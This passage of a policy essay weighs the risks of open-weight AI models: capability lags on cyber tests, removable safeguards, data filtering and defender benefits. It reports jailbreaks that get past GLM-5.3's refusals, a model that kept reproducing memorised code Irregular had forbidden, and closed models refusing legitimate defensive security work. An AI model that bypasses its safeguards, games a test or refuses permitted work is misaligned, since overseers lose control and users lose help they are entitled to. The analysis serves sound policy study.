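6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. A major one here is that defenders fix flaws about as fast as attackers find them.

Suppose a gang could break into 20 hospitals a year with older tools and 50 with an open model. The model's marginal risk is the additional 30 hospitals a year. If defenders use the same model to fix flaws and the gang gets into only 28, the marginal risk falls to 8.

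In their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding to be low, because defenders had benefited from earlier tools of this kind. Kapoor and Narayanan admit in a 2026 essay that the earlier transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. The 2024 paper covers seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and scams, and finds that past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk in most cases. An article for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls an MIT study a cautionary tale about leaving out the comparison with closed models and web search. Kapoor and colleagues say that the evidence was insufficient and that the risk would change as models and defences improved, and they do not conclude that open models are safe.

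*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, goes further by proposing that governments permit powerful open models by default. They should restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less costly measures cannot reduce, and should have a minimum level of confidence in their estimates before acting. The commentator fears "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses have to rent essential technology from a few companies. Open models let them adapt the technology and keep their data private. Developers had by then shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

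The commentator does accept that, if necessary, the law could require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a body such as the UK AI Security Institute, and document why they decided to release the model. This would warn a government of danger, but the developer could still release the model unless the government also had the power to intervene.

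The commentator also concedes that an open model may be impossible to withdraw, which is the main reason not to wait for proof. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm it would then do if published, D the cost of delaying release by a year, and q the chance that a year of testing would reveal the danger. Delay is worthwhile on average if:

q × p × H > D

If the delay costs $1 billion, the harm would be $200 billion and testing has an even chance of finding the danger, waiting is worthwhile whenever p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 1 per cent, which is far short of proof. Low confidence in p is not in itself a reason to publish, because the developer can still publish later but cannot take back a model once it is released.

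The same formula also shows the critics' strongest arguments. If another developer is about to publish an equally capable model, waiting avoids little of the harm. Officials can also justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough H, and requiring confident evidence protects against that. The case for caution is therefore strongest for a limited delay with serious testing, and much weaker for an indefinite ban.

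### Time to adapt

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued for a similar position in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees with supporters of control that advanced AI could help terrorists commit mass murder, but disagrees that the answer is to keep it from them indefinitely.

Toner argues that the cost of building the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. A government can follow the most advanced systems by watching a few enormous data centres, but keeping a particular ability from terrorists, such as help with engineering smallpox, gets harder every year. She compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil make anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

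Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She says governments and companies should use it to strengthen the computer security of essential services, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She supports better forecasts of what models will soon be able to do, and limited measures to lengthen the buffer, including keeping new frontier models closed at first. She thinks many advocates of nonproliferation privately want little more than a delay of a year or two, and harm their cause by sounding as if they want permanent control.

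Toner admits that the buffer could be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also doubts that adaptation would help much against AI systems that escape human control. Adaptation is also difficult because it needs many institutions to act. Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour the same approach but call it resilience, say the American government has neglected it partly because restricting a few companies is easier than coordinating agencies, passing laws and funding defences.

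Some supporters of licensing have come to recommend adaptation as a complement to controls. Anderljung, for example, was the senior author of *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such limits impede good uses as well as bad ones.

### The July 2026 letter

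The dispute became a public campaign in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, American officials had already considered several restrictions on Chinese models, including one that would let companies host the models only if they accepted liability for security breaches. Colleagues worried about innovation had blocked these plans, but the plans looked more likely to return after Kimi K3's success.

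Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the version of the industry's letter published on 24 July, has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mistral. Other reports give higher totals because organisations kept joining, including Google and OpenAI over the following weekend. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) gives more than 50 on 28 July. PPC Land lists 77 and dates them all to 24 July, but its list must come from a later version because it includes Google and OpenAI. Willison counted 235 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and the copy on Microsoft's website had more than 270 a day later.

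The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want it to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. They admit that nobody can control weights after release, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Anthropic, which did not sign, replied that wide access could just as well favour attackers.

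Many of the signatories would gain from what they ask for. Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune that open models could increase the use of AI and therefore sales of chips from firms like Nvidia. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon can rent out the computers that run them, and start-ups can build products on them without paying for a closed model. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for Google and OpenAI, which still depend on selling access to closed models, as Anthropic does (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). They may have signed out of conviction, but signing was also easy because the letter does not oblige anyone to publish a model.

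The two sides had come closer on testing than the quarrel suggested. Anthropic thought its call for mandatory tests was "close to a consensus". The AI Frontiers commentator had accepted outside evaluation before release, and Kapoor and Narayanan saw some value in voluntary evaluations that gave defenders time to prepare. The letter's signatories praised "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", but they did not ask for any test to be compulsory or say what should happen when a model failed. They also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while a test before release is meant to catch harm before it happens.

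Similar tests can lead to different rules. Hedlin (2026) opposes banning open models but expects them to need separate safety rules. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, he calls for the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. This would give developers a reason to build safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

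## Evidence on the disputed points: speed of spread, removable safeguards and defence

### How fast capabilities spread

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that others commonly matched a new result within one to two years. Kapoor and Narayanan now think controls could delay the spread by a few months at most. Some of the clearest evidence concerns hacking, where testers can check directly whether an attack on a simulated target worked.

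In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. The easiest suited a technical person with little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight needed an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also told models to attack simulated company networks. The main network had about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

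The best open-weight model in the study was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June. On the narrow tasks it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. In the simulated network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

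AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than tasks, and a model may get stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or cannot keep a long plan going. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag. It also warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

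Z.ai soon provided a test of that. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it off the market, as Chmura (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. Only trusted defenders could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic described it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. (An exploit is code that turns a software flaw into a way of breaking in.)

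On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have no end date for the registration they require from users of their strongest hacking models.

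Two assessments followed in September. On the 17th the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, about four months behind the best American models. On the 29th Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that models like Mythos Preview had now reached the public. The dates give the following lags:

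- from one announcement to the other, 7 April to 14 August: 129 days, or about 4.2 months
- from the first announcement to the open weights, 7 April to about 28 August: 143 days, or about 4.7 months

This assumes that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be chance. In a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 per cent, Mythos Preview at 6 per cent and GLM-5.2 at none.

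CAISI found a much wider gap. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 per cent on the browser test, where the best American score was 100 per cent, and 9.4 per cent on another test, where the best American score was 44.4 per cent. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American result, which may not have been Mythos Preview's. An open model can therefore match the best closed model from April and still be well behind the best one from September.

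Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its verdict needs outside support. Japan's AI Safety Institute provides some. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). The research group Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model for hacking, but puts it 6 to 7 months behind, Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

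These estimates can differ by two or three months depending on the tests used, which is a large difference when the lag itself is only four to seven months. Across all kinds of ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, shorter than its figure for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall.

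Some results are less favourable to open models. In July UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, the Moonshot model behind that month's dispute over Chinese open models. On average it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It never gained full control of the target in the 41 browser tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. But it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so a weakly defended company could have reason to worry even about a model with a poor average. The gap also narrowed quickly. GLM-5.3, announced a month later, scored nearly twice Kimi K3's 32 per cent on the browser test.

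*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests, where the model had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in public code, code it remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular forbade it.

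This makes scores for finding flaws in well-known programs less reliable, since a model that remembers the original code can spot what someone has changed. It does not weaken the evidence from the three completed attacks, which were a different test. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so the problem does not necessarily make the lag look shorter than it is.

Another objection is that closed developers may have much stronger unreleased models, so comparing announced models may understate their lead. A larger lead matters for competition between companies and for defenders who can get early access to the stronger models. It matters less to a hospital with old software, because a criminal with a model as good as Mythos Preview is just as dangerous even if a laboratory has something better.

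#### What rules could slow

Distillation might explain some of the speed. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official called this the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

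The GLM-5.3 case partly supports the second view. Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model by letting it practise hacking in controlled environments, which does not require copying anyone's answers. Z.ai also could not have just signed up for Mythos Preview. It may still have learned from other American models, so stricter rules on distillation might have delayed GLM-5.3. They would probably not have prevented it.

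There is less evidence about theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case by December 2025. A victim may not notice a theft or may keep it quiet, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that weights are safe. None of the accounts of GLM-5.3 suggests that Z.ai needed stolen weights to catch up.

Rules based on a compute threshold can miss models that advance the frontier. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53 and the example in the 2023 white paper. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, though he still thought computing might be the most important resource for AI research. He also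 said that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. A regulator relying on such estimates could have thought the threshold covered models that in fact fell below it.

The evidence on speed favours the critics of licensing. Less than five months after Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview, a rival abroad published GLM-5.3, which was comparable at least in hacking. But Anthropic withheld its model voluntarily, and no government has tried a binding licence for open weights, so the case cannot show how well one would work. No one knows how soon GLM-5.3 would have appeared without American limits on chip exports, either. To find out whether the lag is shrinking, AISI would have to repeat its tests on several more generations of models, using tasks that could not have been in their training data. A similar series for biology would be even more useful,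 since vaccines take longer to prepare than software patches.

### Whether safeguards survive release

Testers had little trouble getting open models to help with hacking. AISI reports that safeguards barely impeded its evaluations. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the refusals did not last. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 also helped with exploits and refused fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did. It seemed harder to manipulate through prompts than other Chinese open models, but CAISI adds that users who run any open model themselves can get around its safeguards.

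Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 in simulated situations and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the technique. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison comes from a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, and Vonk notes that customers cannot attempt some of the techniques through Anthropic's service because they have no access to the weights. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse, but it is a fair measure of what an attacker can do with each product, which is what matters for release.

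Z.ai spent two weeks on safety before publishing GLM-5.3, but Anthropic wrote that the model came "without meaningful safeguards". As Vonk says, both accounts can be true if the work went into refusals that users could remove. A single person can remove them and share the altered copy with people who could not have done it themselves.

#### Removing the knowledge instead

A safeguard might last longer if the model never learns the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering out documents related to biological threats before training language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). The filtered models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered ones but did about as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000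 training steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of text). That was more than ten times better than earlier methods of protecting a finished model.

These models were small by the standards of 2026, and 300 million tokens is a tiny fraction of the data used to train one. A determined state could use more. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering seems better suited to biology, where some of the necessary knowledge is specialised, than to hacking. A model that can repair software already has much of the knowledge needed to attack it.

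Another approach is to assume that the safeguards will fail and measure what the model can do without them. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one, with about 117 billion parameters, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level that OpenAI classed as high risk. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

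This comes closer to testing marginal risk than asking an unaltered model harmful questions and counting refusals. It also addresses the concern in the 2023 paper about what further training could add to an open model. But OpenAI chose both the threshold and the tests, and had an interest in releasing the model. The result also covers only the training methods OpenAI's researchers tried in 2025, and anyone who finds a better method later can still use it on the released weights.

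The evidence favours the supporters of control, at least for safeguards that rely on refusals. Filtering training data may be an exception in biology. To settle that, outside researchers would have to filter the data for a model near the frontier, then try to restore the missing knowledge with search tools and as much computing as a well-funded attacker could afford.

### Attackers and defenders

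It may not matter much that safeguards can be removed if defenders gain more from open models than attackers do. Toner's case for an "adaptation buffer" depends on what defenders accomplish before a capability spreads. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders using Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That count is Anthropic's own, and finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone writes a patch and they install it. The weights of GLM-5.3 came out less than five months after Glasswing began, which left little time for organisations that update their systems slowly.

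Open models have also found flaws. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 discovered 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, as SC Media reports in *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). This count, too, is the developer's own. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for weaknesses, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that GLM-5.3 could make such scans cheaper for companies. Lower prices could make a real difference to small defenders, but attackers pay the same prices. In AISI's simulated network, a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

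One of Anthropic's experiments shows how closely defensive and criminal uses overlap. According to Vonk, a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer, which a criminal would not have done.

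During an accidental cyberattack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, closed models refused to do the defensive work, so Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar experience, in which the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 flagged a request to scan the writer's own software for weaknesses. Safeguards on closed models therefore hinder some defensive work, which counts of blocked attacks leave out. A developer could reduce this problem by verifying defenders' identities, but a company in the middle of a break-in may not have time to apply for verification.

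Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital cannot. This is persuasive for hospitals but applies less to a browser maker that can send a patch to every user within days. Whether attackers or defenders gain more therefore probably depends on who has to install the patch.

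In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects private models to help criminals with many tasks at once. A gang could supervise teams of hacking agents through a whole break-in, with no outside company watching. This is a forecast about GLM-5.2 and its successors, and it documents no attacks that used them. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so a teenager couldn't run it on a laptop, but a gang could run it on rented servers.

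There is much less evidence about actual harm than there is from tests. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a criminal group may need more than a month to build a new tool into its operations.

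Attacks are also harder to trace to an open model. Saxe points to two reports in which Anthropic documented criminals and spies using AI for hacking. Anthropic could write them because it can see how people use its models, while Z.ai cannot see what happens on someone else's server. Public records will therefore tend to undercount harm from open models relative to closed ones. However, the attack on Hugging Face came from a closed developer's systems, so keeping weights private did not prevent it.

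So far the evidence on real-world harm favours the open-source advocates, but only slightly, because few people could see the harm if it occurred. An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends putting the effort into better security instead. It would be easier to judge whether that effort is keeping up if Anthropic and Z.ai published how many of the flaws their models found had since been patched, and how long it took. Investigators would also need to look for traces of particular models after break-ins, and compare how often attackers succeeded before and after each major release.
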